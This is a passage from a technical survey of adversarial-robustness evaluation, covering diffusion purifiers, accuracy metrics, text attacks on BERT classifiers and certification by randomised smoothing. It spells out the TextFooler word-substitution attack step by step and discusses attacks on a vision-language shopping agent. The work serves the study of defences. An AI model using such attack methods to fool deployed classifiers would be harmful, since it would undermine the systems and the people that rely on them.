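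Nie and colleagues limit the total change in their Theorem 3.2. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert \le \lVert \epsilon_a \rVert + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)} - 1}\;C_\delta + \gamma(t^*)\,C_s$$

Here x is the clean picture, x̂ the purified one and ε_a the attacker's perturbation. γ(t*) is 0 when t* is 0 and grows with t*. C_δ depends on δ and the number of colour values, and C_s is twice the theorem's upper bound on the score network's output. For an unaltered picture the first term is zero, and the other two terms, which both grow with t*, limit the damage the purifier can do by itself.

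With the usual noise schedule and 95% confidence, the second term for a CIFAR-10 image with colour values from −1 to 1 is about 27 at t* = 0.1 and 58 at t* = 0.2. A perturbation within a budget of 8/255 has a length of at most about 3.5 on the same scale. The bound is loose, since no two images can be more than 111 apart.

The theorem covers only one side of the trade-off. Its first term doesn't shrink as t* grows, so the bound is lowest at t* = 0, where the purifier does nothing. A separate theorem supports adding noise by showing that it makes the distributions of attacked and clean pictures more alike. Neither theorem gives the best t*, so researchers have to find it by experiment.

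### Accuracy at different strengths

Lee and Kim varied the number of noising steps from 30 to 300, out of the 1,000 that would turn a CIFAR-10 picture into pure noise. Natural accuracy fell as the steps increased. Adversarial accuracy under PGD with EOT rose up to 200 steps and then fell. Between 100 and 200 steps, it rose from 44.77% to 50.43% with random denoising and from 37.15% to 51.29% with deterministic denoising. Li and colleagues found that adversarial accuracy kept rising as they added noise, perhaps because they stopped before the point where it starts to fall.

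*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* gives both accuracies for DiffPure on ImageNet, under PGD with a budget of 4/255:

| t* | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.96% | 40.63% |
| 0.3 | 72.85% | 48.24% |
| 0.4 | 61.71% | 41.67% |

In these results, raising the purifier strength from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers natural accuracy by 1.1 points and raises accuracy under attack by 7.6 points. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers both, because the purifier destroys so much image content that the resulting errors outweigh the extra protection.

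The best strength also depends on the attack. Nie and colleagues give the best t* on CIFAR-10 as 0.075 for ℓ∞ attacks, 0.1 for ℓ2 attacks and 0.15 for attacks that shift pixels. The first two values are probably swapped, since the main experiments use 0.1 for ℓ∞ and 0.075 for ℓ2. A weak attack can make strong purification look better than it is. Lee and Kim found that measured accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, and that the gap grew as the noise increased.

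Even t* doesn't fully specify the strength. When Li and colleagues cut the number of random denoising steps from 100 to 5, natural accuracy fell from 90.49% to 68.75%, but with deterministic denoising it fell only from 93.50% to 92.38%. Lee and Kim's curves use five denoising steps, so coarse denoising may explain part of the loss in the random version. Repeating the purification also strengthens it. On ImageNet, purifying twice instead of once lowered Lee and Kim's natural accuracy from 64.80% to 59.06% and raised adversarial accuracy from 19.84% to 25.00%.

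### Comparing purifiers at the same natural accuracy

*PurSAMERE* reports three strengths of one purifier on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The purifier searches near the received picture for one that a score network can reconstruct well after adding noise. The strength setting is the search radius in the ℓ2 norm. The noise is fixed, and the white-box attacker knows it:

| Radius | Natural | Grey-box PGD | White-box BPDA, 20 steps |
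|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

Under the grey-box attack, the weakest setting is best on both measures. Under the white-box attack, each increase in radius lowers natural accuracy by about 2.7 points, but the first raises adversarial accuracy by 15.2 points and the second by only 5.7. If all errors are equally harmful, radius 2 gives the most correct answers when white-box attacks make up less than about 15% of inputs, radius 2.5 between 15% and 33%, and radius 3 above that.

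These are three points on a curve, and the choice of which one to report can decide a comparison. PurSAMERE at radius 3 has 69.08% adversarial accuracy, while Adaptive Denoising Purification with noise of 0.1 has 41.06% in Yoon and colleagues' tests. PurSAMERE's figure is 28 points higher, but its natural accuracy is 7.4 points lower.

Comparing adversarial accuracy at the same natural accuracy is fairer. Yoon and colleagues tested Adaptive Denoising Purification at settings with natural accuracies on either side of PurSAMERE's 88.45%. A straight line between those results gives it about 62.9% adversarial accuracy at that point, against PurSAMERE's 63.35%. At 91.18% natural accuracy, Adaptive Denoising Purification gets about 52.7% and PurSAMERE 48.17%. Most of the 28-point lead therefore comes from the choice of purifier strength.

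This comparison doesn't show which purifier is more robust, because the attacks differed. Yoon and colleagues' attacker averaged over unpredictable noise, and a later attack using direct gradients halved the accuracy of their default system. PurSAMERE's designers attacked it using only BPDA's approximate gradient. They also trained one classifier on pictures purified at radius 3 and used it for all three settings, so retraining it for the weaker settings might improve those results. A proper comparison would apply equally strong attacks to both purifiers at several purification strengths. One purifier is clearly better only if its curve is higher over the whole range that matters to the user. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how much natural accuracy the user can give up.

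Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use this matching in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. They study an agent that uses a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, to choose one of five products on a shop page. They define "clean cost" as original accuracy minus natural accuracy. A diffusion purifier called Divide-and-Conquer had a clean cost of 3.0 points. For each simple alternative, such as JPEG compression or added noise, they chose the setting with the highest clean cost up to 3.0 points.

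Against visible perturbations from an attacker unaware of the defence, the purifier kept 85.0% accuracy, while the best alternative with a matched loss of clean accuracy kept 40.0%. The strongest JPEG setting kept 68.3% but lost 7.5 points of clean accuracy. The adversarial figures come from only 60 pages, but the 95% interval for the 45-point gap starts at 30.8 points. The matching is less certain, because the interval for the purifier's loss of clean accuracy runs from −0.3 to 6.5 points.

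### Recoloured pictures

Natural accuracy also depends on the test pictures. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, Chen and Lu argue that diffusion purifiers damage slightly unusual pictures, and that this damage cannot be detected from accuracy on the standard test set. Classifiers usually train on recoloured, rotated or blended pictures as well as the originals, so they learn to tolerate such changes. Diffusion models usually train without those alterations, because they are meant to generate natural pictures. A diffusion purifier may therefore make an unusual picture more typical and cause the classifier to mislabel it, even though the classifier would have labelled the unpurified picture correctly.

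To test this, Chen and Lu made ColoredImageNet by recolouring ImageNet pictures to match each of 20 other pictures, which made the dataset 20 times larger. They also used ImageNet-C, a standard collection of corrupted pictures. They compared several diffusion purifiers with their own non-diffusion purifier, MAEP, which learns to restore attacked pictures and fill in hidden patches. The attacks did not account for the purifier.

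Chen and Lu report that DiffPure and two other diffusion purifiers, ScoreOpt and MimicDiffusion, lost about twice as much accuracy as MAEP on the recoloured pictures. They show these results only as bar charts. For ordinary ImageNet pictures they give numbers, all with a ResNet-50 classifier and an attack budget of 4/255:

| System | Unaltered pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.85% | 0% |
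| MAEP | 77.97% | 73.94% |
| DiffPure | 70.01% | 67.11% |
| ScoreOpt | 70.07% | 66.02% |
| DDA, another diffusion purifier | 77.92% | 1.37% |

The rows for DiffPure and ScoreOpt come from other papers. In their discussion, Chen and Lu report a "clean accuracy" of about 75% for MAEP and 68.60% for DiffPure, but those figures are averages of natural and adversarial accuracy.

The results support the narrower claim that these three diffusion purifiers handle recoloured pictures worse than MAEP. Nie and colleagues had already listed sensitivity to colour as a limitation of DiffPure. But DiffPure also did worse than MAEP on the ordinary test set, losing 10.8 points to MAEP's 2.9. To show that natural accuracy hides the damage, Chen and Lu would need two purifiers that score the same on ordinary pictures but differently on shifted ones. DDA and MAEP differ by only 0.05 points on ordinary pictures,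 but Chen and Lu left DDA out of the ImageNet-C comparison because it gave almost no protection against attacks.

Their discussion also doesn't say how much accuracy the bare classifier loses on recoloured pictures. Write D for the ordinary test set and D′ for the shifted one. The purifier's extra damage on shifted pictures is

$$\left[A_{\text{orig}}(D') - A_{\text{nat}}(D')\right] - \left[A_{\text{orig}}(D) - A_{\text{nat}}(D)\right]$$

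Suppose recolouring lowers accuracy by 5 points with no purifier, 6 with MAEP and 12 with DiffPure. DiffPure's drop is twice MAEP's, as in the paper, but MAEP adds 1 point to the drop that occurs without a purifier, while DiffPure adds 7. If there were no drop without a purifier, MAEP would add 6 points and DiffPure 12.

Another of Chen and Lu's experiments goes against the explanation. For CIFAR-100 pictures, DiffPure had 61.98% natural accuracy with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100, but 81.00% with one trained on CIFAR-10. The original accuracy was 81.66%, so the model trained on the wrong dataset barely reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. Accuracy under attack fell from 61.19% to 40.00%. These results look more like weaker purification than like pictures being pulled towards the wrong training set. Chen and Lu don't mention a change in purification strength.

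The purifier's strength may also explain part of the main result. MAEP changes pictures much less than DiffPure, so it would probably damage any kind of picture less. Its protection against an informed attacker is unknown. DISCO, an earlier purifier trained with a similar loss, had 0% adversarial accuracy when Lee and Kim attacked it using direct gradients.

Lin and colleagues provide clearer evidence that natural accuracy depends on the pictures. When they shrank each input to 256 × 256 pixels before purification, as Divide-and-Conquer normally does, the loss of natural accuracy on shop pages rose from 3.0 to 16.5 points. On photographs where the agent had to read text, the loss rose from 4.0 to 35.7 points, but the number of purified copies used in the vote on each answer also fell from 20 to 8. With another rule for combining copies, the loss at full resolution was 10.8 points, so most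 of the increase appears to come from shrinking small text.

### Letting clean pictures skip the purifier

A detector can raise natural accuracy without improving the purifier. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) sends pictures that its detector labels clean straight to the classifier and purifies only the rest. *FlowPure* (2025) reports early results for a detector based on how fast its generative model initially moves a picture, since attacked pictures tend to move faster at first.

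Suppose a classifier has 95% original accuracy, and purifying every picture gives 88% natural and 50% adversarial accuracy. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of clean pictures, and these are typical of the whole set, natural accuracy becomes 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 88 = 94.3%. If it misses 20% of attacked pictures and the classifier gets all of those wrong, adversarial accuracy falls to 40%. The purifier still does the same damage to each clean picture it receives, but natural accuracy drops less because it receives only 10% of them.

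However, the flagged pictures are unlikely to be typical. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests a detector that smooths a picture and measures how much the output of a deepfake classifier changes. On the classifier under attack, the detector separated attacked pictures well from clean fakes, but not from ordinary photographs compressed as JPEGs. A detector with this weakness would send many harmless compressed pictures to the purifier, so natural accuracy measured on an uncompressed test set would be too optimistic. An informed attacker would also try to fool the detector.

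*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets the noise level for each image according to the size of its score. Lin and colleagues found that, on shop pages, such estimates added no robustness over a single fixed noise level that reduced natural accuracy by the same amount. Here too, a defence's higher natural accuracy may come from purifying some inputs less strongly.

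### Reporting natural accuracy in more detail

A fuller report would give both natural and adversarial accuracy at every purifier strength tested. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tests five noise levels, but its purification test uses only attacked pictures, so the results don't show how much purification reduces accuracy on unaltered ones.

The report would also give original and natural accuracy on shifted pictures, and results for each class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures in each of its ten classes, so a purifier that lowered natural accuracy by 5 points could have caused errors on half the pictures in one class and none in the others. A sample of 512 pictures has only about 51 per class, so the standard error for a class with 90% accuracy is about 4 points.

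Finally, the report would count the correct answers the purifier made wrong and the wrong answers it corrected, for each class and each kind of shift. These counts require only the labels with and without the purifier. Even DiffPure could process the full CIFAR-10 test set one picture at a time in about 29 hours, far less time than a strong white-box attack needs.

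## Original accuracy and attack success rate in text classification

Many papers on image purifiers leave out original accuracy, but papers that attack text classifiers usually report it. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the TextFooler attack and listed each classifier's "original accuracy" beside its "after-attack accuracy". The main tables cover undefended classifiers, so after-attack accuracy there is a baseline rather than the adversarial accuracy of a defended system.

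TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms until the label changes. The attacker can't see inside the classifier, but can submit texts and read the probability of each label:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. Rank the words by this effect, leaving out very common ones such as "the".
2. For the highest-ranked word, collect up to 50 words with similar meanings and keep those that are the same part of speech.
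3. Try each candidate in the text, and discard it if a separate program judges that the meaning of the text has changed too much.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the label, choose the one that best preserves the meaning and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and go on to the next word.

In one film review, the attack changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier's label flipped.

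Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test texts from each dataset. The table gives their results for BERT, a network pre-trained on large amounts of text, on IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) and AG's News (news items on four topics):

| | IMDB | AG's News |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 90.9% | 94.2% |
| After-attack accuracy | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| Words changed | 6.1% | 22.0% |
| Semantic similarity | 0.86 | 0.57 |
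| Queries per text | 1,134 | 357 |
| Average length | 215 words | 43 words |

The accuracies after the attack are almost the same, but the attack changed more than a fifth of the words in the news items and only about one in sixteen in the reviews. The original accuracies were measured on the same 1,000 texts as the attack results. On the full test sets, they were 92.2% and 94.6%.

### Attack success rate

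Papers on text often report an attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. If A_before and A_after are the accuracies on the same inputs before and after the attack, the success rate is

$$s = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

For BERT on IMDB this is (90.9 − 13.6)/90.9, or 85.0%.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly before an attack and 300 afterwards. The same result gives five different percentages:

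| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the attack | 300/1,000 | 30% |
| Error rate after the attack | 700/1,000 | 70% |
| Drop in accuracy | (900 − 300)/1,000 | 60 points |
| Attack success rate | 600/900 | 66.7% |
| Accuracy on texts that were right before the attack | 300/900 | 33.3% |

A reader who knows the original accuracy can calculate accuracy after the attack from the success rate s, as A_after = A_before(1 − s). Without the original accuracy, a success rate of 66.7% implies only that accuracy after the attack is at most 33.3%.

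The conversion also requires the attack to skip texts the classifier already gets wrong. The procedure in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) skips these texts and divides the number of successful attacks by the number of texts attacked. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) instead divides the number of misclassified texts by the number of all the texts the attack altered. If the attack altered all 1,000 texts in the example, this definition would give 70%.

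A paper's wording doesn't always make clear which denominator it uses. Jin and colleagues define success as wrong predictions divided by "the total number of adversarial examples", which could mean all the texts or only those the classifier got right before the attack. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, their attack cut one classifier's accuracy from 84.3% to 3.5%. That is an error rate of 96.5% over all the texts, and a success rate of 95.8% over those it originally got right. They report 95.8%, so they must have left out the texts it already got wrong.

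Mixing the two denominators can reverse a comparison. Suppose one paper tests defence A, whose accuracy falls from 90% to 30%, and reports a success rate of 66.7%. Another paper tests defence B, whose accuracy falls from 80% to 32%, but counts every wrong answer as a success and reports 68%. B appears slightly easier to attack. But if B's rate were calculated the same way as A's, it would be 60%, lower than A's 66.7%. B also classifies more texts correctly under attack, 32% against 30%.

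### Limits on changes to text

Text has no agreed equivalent of the budget ε. A reader can see even the smallest possible change, which is replacing, adding or removing one character, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues illustrate this in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" alters one word and changes the meaning, while a version full of misspellings is much further from the original but keeps the meaning. They sort the possible limits on changes into four kinds, covering meaning, grammar, overlap in characters, and whether a reader would suspect that someone had altered the text.

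The columns for words changed and semantic similarity therefore partly substitute for a perturbation budget. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), the GAversary attack lowered accuracy further than two older attacks did. But against BERT on short film reviews, it changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 13.7% and 12.0% for the others, and its altered texts were slightly less similar to the originals. Part of GAversary's advantage may come from these larger changes. It also needed just under twice as many queries as one of the older attacks, which would matter if the classifier's owner limited queries.

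Unlike ε, which is a limit set in advance, these columns give averages that the tester measures after the attack. The attack may therefore change 20% of the words in some reviews even if the average is 6.1%. TextFooler's limits are its similarity thresholds, and published accounts of them differ. Jin and colleagues require a similarity of at least 0.7 between a word and its substitute, but Morris and colleagues give the threshold as 0.5, which a later group also used to reproduce the published results. In Jin and colleagues' description, the attack compares the altered text with the original, but in their pseudo-code it compares each new version with the previous one, so a text could drift a long way in small steps. PGD prevents such drift by measuring every change from the original image.

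The share of words changed is also a poor measure of an attack's strength. When Jin and colleagues changed 22.0% of the words in each news item, BERT's accuracy was 12.5% if they chose the words by importance and 80.8% if they chose them at random.

### Whether altered texts keep their labels

An altered text is an adversarial example only if its correct label stays the same, and checking this requires human readers. Jin and colleagues asked two judges to label 100 altered texts from each of two datasets, mixed with the originals. The labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for SNLI.

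Larger and stricter checks were less favourable. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults correctly labelled 88.78% of original texts but only 71.86% of texts altered by nine attacks. The difference was statistically significant for five of the nine attacks. People also mislabelled some of the originals, so the alterations account for about 17 points of the 28% error rate on altered texts. But results vary by attack. Judges in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) correctly classified 94% of altered IMDB reviews.

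Morris and colleagues asked readers whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, close to "not sure". They asked about meaning rather than similarity because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. In half of the texts, a grammar checker found more errors after TextFooler's changes than before.

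A tester can also underestimate robust accuracy when an attack changes a text's correct label. If the allowed set S contains only alterations that preserve the correct label, and the attack uses one outside S, the tester may count a classifier's correct answer as an error.

*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) corrects for this with an estimated "real" success rate, which counts only the altered texts that people say keep their meaning. If people reject 150 of the 600 successes in the earlier example, the success rate falls from 66.7% to 50%. But a rejected text doesn't show that the classifier is robust on that input, since the attacker might have found a valid alteration by searching further. *LBA* (2026) supplements human ratings with GPT-4o, which is cheaper but may also misread an altered text.

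Morris and colleagues instead enforced stricter limits during the search, raising the minimum similarity to 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, and adding a grammar checker. On IMDB, readers' average rating rose from 3.41 to 4.06, and the success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. With an original accuracy of 90.9%, accuracy after the attack would rise from 13.6% to about 78%. Robust accuracy under these limits may be lower than 78%.

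They also compared TextFooler's search with the genetic search of an older attack, which repeatedly combines and alters promising texts. Each search attacked BERT on short film reviews under both sets of limits:

| Limits | TextFooler's search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Original TextFooler limits | 91.1% success | 95.0% success |
| Stricter limits | 10.6% success | 12.0% success |

Changing the limits shifted the success rate by more than 80 points, while changing the search shifted it by less than 4. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic attack, but with the same limits the genetic search succeeded more often, though it used more than 40 times as many queries.

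### A purifier for text

*Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) adapts purification to text. The system makes ten copies of a text, hides random words in each copy and inserts extra blanks. BERT fills in the gaps, and the classifier averages its probabilities over the ten results, much as Adaptive Denoising Purification averages over noisy copies of an image.

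The table gives their results for BERT under TextFooler, with 12 or 50 candidate substitutes for each word:

| Dataset | System | Unaltered texts | 12 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | No defence | 94.1% | 20.4% | 2.8% |
| IMDB | Purifier | 93.0% | 81.5% | 51.0% |
| AG's News | No defence | 92.0% | 32.8% | 19.4% |
| AG's News | Purifier | 90.6% | 61.5% | 34.9% |

The paper's "Origin" column reports accuracy on unaltered texts, which is original accuracy in the undefended rows and natural accuracy in the purifier's rows. The purifier lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews by only 1.1 points. The attack lowers accuracy by another 42 points with 50 candidates and by another 11.5 with 12. Li and colleagues argue that the shorter list is a fairer test because 50 candidates allow substitutions that badly damage the text. But the shorter list also favours the defence, and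 their results tables don't give the share of words changed or the similarity for either list.

The rows for undefended RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT, are identical for IMDB and AG's News in all five columns, probably because of a copying error. The original accuracy of 97.3% is therefore unreliable for at least one of the datasets.

Some of the protection comes from adversarial training. In the main system, one adversarially trained network both purifies and classifies the text. In a smaller test on 100 reviews with 12 candidates, this system had 93% natural and 86% adversarial accuracy, compared with 94% and 72% for an ordinary classifier with a separate purifier.

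The purifier's randomness may also have weakened the attack, as it may have weakened SPSA against Adaptive Denoising Purification. TextFooler also compares probabilities from different queries, and the system hides different words each time. Li and colleagues found that using more copies didn't improve robustness further, and suggest that averaging over more copies makes the probabilities smoother, which helps the attacker. If they are right, an attacker who averaged several queries for each candidate could probably reduce the 51.0%.

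The attack success rate can make a less accurate defence look better. Li and colleagues also list ASCC, a defence that uses the attacker's list of possible substitutes. On IMDB, the genetic attack lowers ASCC's accuracy from 77.0% to 71.0% and the purifier's from 93.0% to 79.0%. The purifier is more accurate by 16 points on unaltered reviews and by 8 points under attack, yet the attack's success rate is about twice as high against the purifier (15.1%) as against ASCC (7.8%).

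Later purifiers kept the general approach. Gietz and Kalita (2024) report in *MaskPure* that masking and refilling works against altered characters as well as altered words. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) uses a large language model to rewrite the text.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports original, natural and adversarial accuracy in one table. Its defence, PURE, removes the strongest shared direction from the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. On SST2, a collection of film-review sentences, BERT has 92.09% original accuracy and 6.32% accuracy under the TextFooler attack. With PURE, it has 90.88% natural and 30.37% adversarial accuracy. The attack success rate falls from 93.14% to 66.59%, and both figures match the formula. Wang and colleagues attacked entire test sets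 rather than samples from them.

PURE's relative drop in accuracy on SST2 averages 58.35% over three attacks, compared with 66.59% for TextFooler alone. All three attacks are several years old and none was designed to target PURE, so its true robust accuracy may be well below 30.37%.

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) describes a training method that limits how sharply a classifier's output can change when words change. The paper measures clean accuracy on the full test set, but accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts that the classifier classifies correctly before the attack. So one IMDB classifier scores 79.4% on unaltered reviews and 92.3% under attack.

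Multiplying the two percentages gives the estimated share of all reviews that the classifier gets right under attack:

| Training method | Unaltered | Under attack, as printed | Under attack, all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBM, an earlier method | 90.2% | 84.3% | 76.0% |
| S-GBT | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |

S-GBT's printed lead of 8 points becomes a deficit of 2.7 points if the GBM row uses the same denominator, and a larger deficit if that row already covers all reviews. On Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions on ten topics, S-GBT's largest printed lead shrinks from 23.4 points to about 8.4, again assuming the same denominator. Bouri and colleagues call the 90.7% behind that lead "certified robust accuracy" in their introduction, but their results table lists it as accuracy under an attack, which does not establish robustness to other alterations.

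*Antares-Smaug* (2026) measures attack success for a defended model and an otherwise similar control only on items that both answer correctly in unaltered form. A defence then can't lower the attack success rate by getting difficult items wrong before the attack. This measure leaves out those mistakes, so the change in clean accuracy has to be reported separately. For the model trained on all four groups of altered examples, that change was −1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −4.6 to +0.5.

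### Usefulness and attack success for language models

Defences for language models need a similar pair of figures for how useful the model remains on harmless requests and how often attacks succeed. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. When the harmless and harmful requests are separate sets, the conversion formula doesn't apply, because the two figures have different denominators. The shopping agent that Lin and colleagues tested in 2026 is closer to a classifier, since each attacked page has an unaltered version. Besides clean cost and accuracy under attack, they report attack success rates with 95% intervals. In their final test they attacked only pages that the undefended agent had answered correctly, so those results don't cover all 300 pages in the test set. Two annotators also classified the product photos and were at least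 as accurate on altered photos as on unaltered ones, which supports the assumption that the alterations didn't change the correct choice.

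## Randomised smoothing and certified accuracy

A better attack can lower a classifier's measured adversarial accuracy but not its certified accuracy, which rests on a proof. By 2019 researchers could compute exact proofs only for networks of moderate size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided this limit by certifying a different classifier, which returns the network's most common answer on noisy copies of the input.

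Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has changed every number in the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}[f(x+\varepsilon) = c], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Networks with ordinary training do badly on such noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues added the same kind of noise to the training pictures.

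Write p_A for the probability of the most likely class under this noise and p_B for that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then keeps its label under every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The theorem holds for any f, including networks of any size and random functions.

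### The idea of the proof

The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x. In the case of two classes, A and B, f returns A on a share p_A of this cloud. An attacker who adds δ moves the centre of the cloud to x + δ. The proof derives the smallest share of the moved cloud that A could have, over all classifiers that return A on a share p_A of the original cloud.

The worst classifier returns A where the moved cloud is thinnest compared with the original. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, that comparison depends only on the position along the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attack moves the centre towards this boundary by ‖δ‖, which leaves A with a share of

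$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Class A's share is greater than one half if ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when p_B = 1 − p_A. Any other classifier with the same p_A gives A at least as large a share, so the label stays the same.

No larger radius follows from p_A and p_B alone, because f could be the worst classifier with those values. But for a particular f, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a single input number, where f returns B on an interval around x and A everywhere else. If the interval contains 49% of the noise cloud, p_A is 0.51, and with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is only 0.006. Moving the cloud in either direction only reduces B's share, so no perturbation could change the smoothed label.

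### Certifying one image

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certification program estimates it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and choose the most frequent class.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is too high with a probability of at most α = 0.1%. Use one minus this bound as the upper bound on p_B.
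4. If the lower bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius R. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the program chose the class for being frequent among the first 100, so reusing those copies would overstate p_A.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and f returns "cat" for 99,100 of the 100,000 copies of a picture. The lower bound on p_A is then about 0.99 and the upper bound on p_B about 0.01, so

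$$R = \frac{0.25}{2}(2.33 + 2.33) \approx 0.58$$

A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 still leaves "cat" with at least 63% of the vote. At a norm of 0.58, the guaranteed share falls to 50%, and the proof does not cover larger perturbations. A perturbation with a norm of 0.58 could change one colour value by 148 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 2.7 levels each.

### Certified accuracy at a radius

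Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images for which the program returns the right class with a radius of at least r. Wrong labels and abstentions count as errors, as do right labels with too small a radius. Cohen and colleagues certified the full CIFAR-10 test set with a 110-layer ResNet, at 15 seconds per picture:

| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
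|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

The column for r = 0 gives the natural accuracy of the smoothed classifier. More noise lowers this accuracy but allows larger radii. Summary tables often give only the best result at each radius, which here would be 61%, 43%, 32% and 22%. No single system achieves all four, because 61% requires σ = 0.25 and 32% requires σ = 0.50. Natural accuracy is 11 points lower at σ = 0.50 than at σ = 0.25.

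Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the researchers call these figures "approximate certified accuracy". Their correction for this error makes little difference on a large test set. For example, if the approximate figure is 61%, the certified accuracy is at least 60.8%, with 99.9% confidence.

For everyday predictions, the system can use far fewer noisy copies, but it then abstains more often. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it labelled 65% of pictures correctly and abstained on 12% with 100 copies. With 10,000 copies, it labelled 69% correctly and abstained on 1%. Natural accuracy therefore depends on the number of copies, even when the base classifier and noise level stay the same.

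An attacker can also exploit abstention. A perturbation slightly smaller than R can't change the label of g, but it may bring the vote close to even, and a system that uses few copies will then often abstain. If the owner passes abstentions to a person, the attack causes delay rather than a wrong label. A tester who counts abstentions as errors would still record a drop in accuracy, which the certificate does not rule out.

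### Bounds from both sides

For the smoothed classifier g, a fixed ℓ2 radius r and any attack a that stays within it,

$$A_{\text{cert}}(r) \le A_{\text{rob}}(r) \le A_{\text{adv}}(a)$$

Better attacks can lower the measured adversarial accuracy, and better proofs or more noise samples can raise the certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy is guaranteed to lie between the two only if all three refer to the same system, images, norm and radius. For example, the certified accuracy of the smoothed classifier g can't be combined with the results of an attack on the base classifier f.

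A table of certified results contains both a lower bound on robust accuracy, which is the certified accuracy, and an upper bound, which is the natural accuracy. For the system with σ = 0.25, robust accuracy at radius 0.5 lies between 42% and 77%. An attack on the same system could lower the upper bound.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports attack and certified results for one smoothed model that classifies network traffic. In one test the figures are 91.4% under attack and 67.5% certified. The certified figure is lower, as expected, but the two are not bounds on the same quantity, because the attack has an ℓ∞ budget, the certificate has an ℓ2 radius, and the 91.4% covers only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. The attack also uses adversarial examples made for a different model, so a direct attack would probably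 lower the 91.4%.

A strong attack on a smoothed classifier needs the right objective. Let F(x)_y be the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, maximise the loss of the average probability:

$$\max_{x'}\ -\log \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[F(x'+\varepsilon)_y\right] \quad\text{rather than}\quad \max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[-\log F(x'+\varepsilon)_y\right]$$

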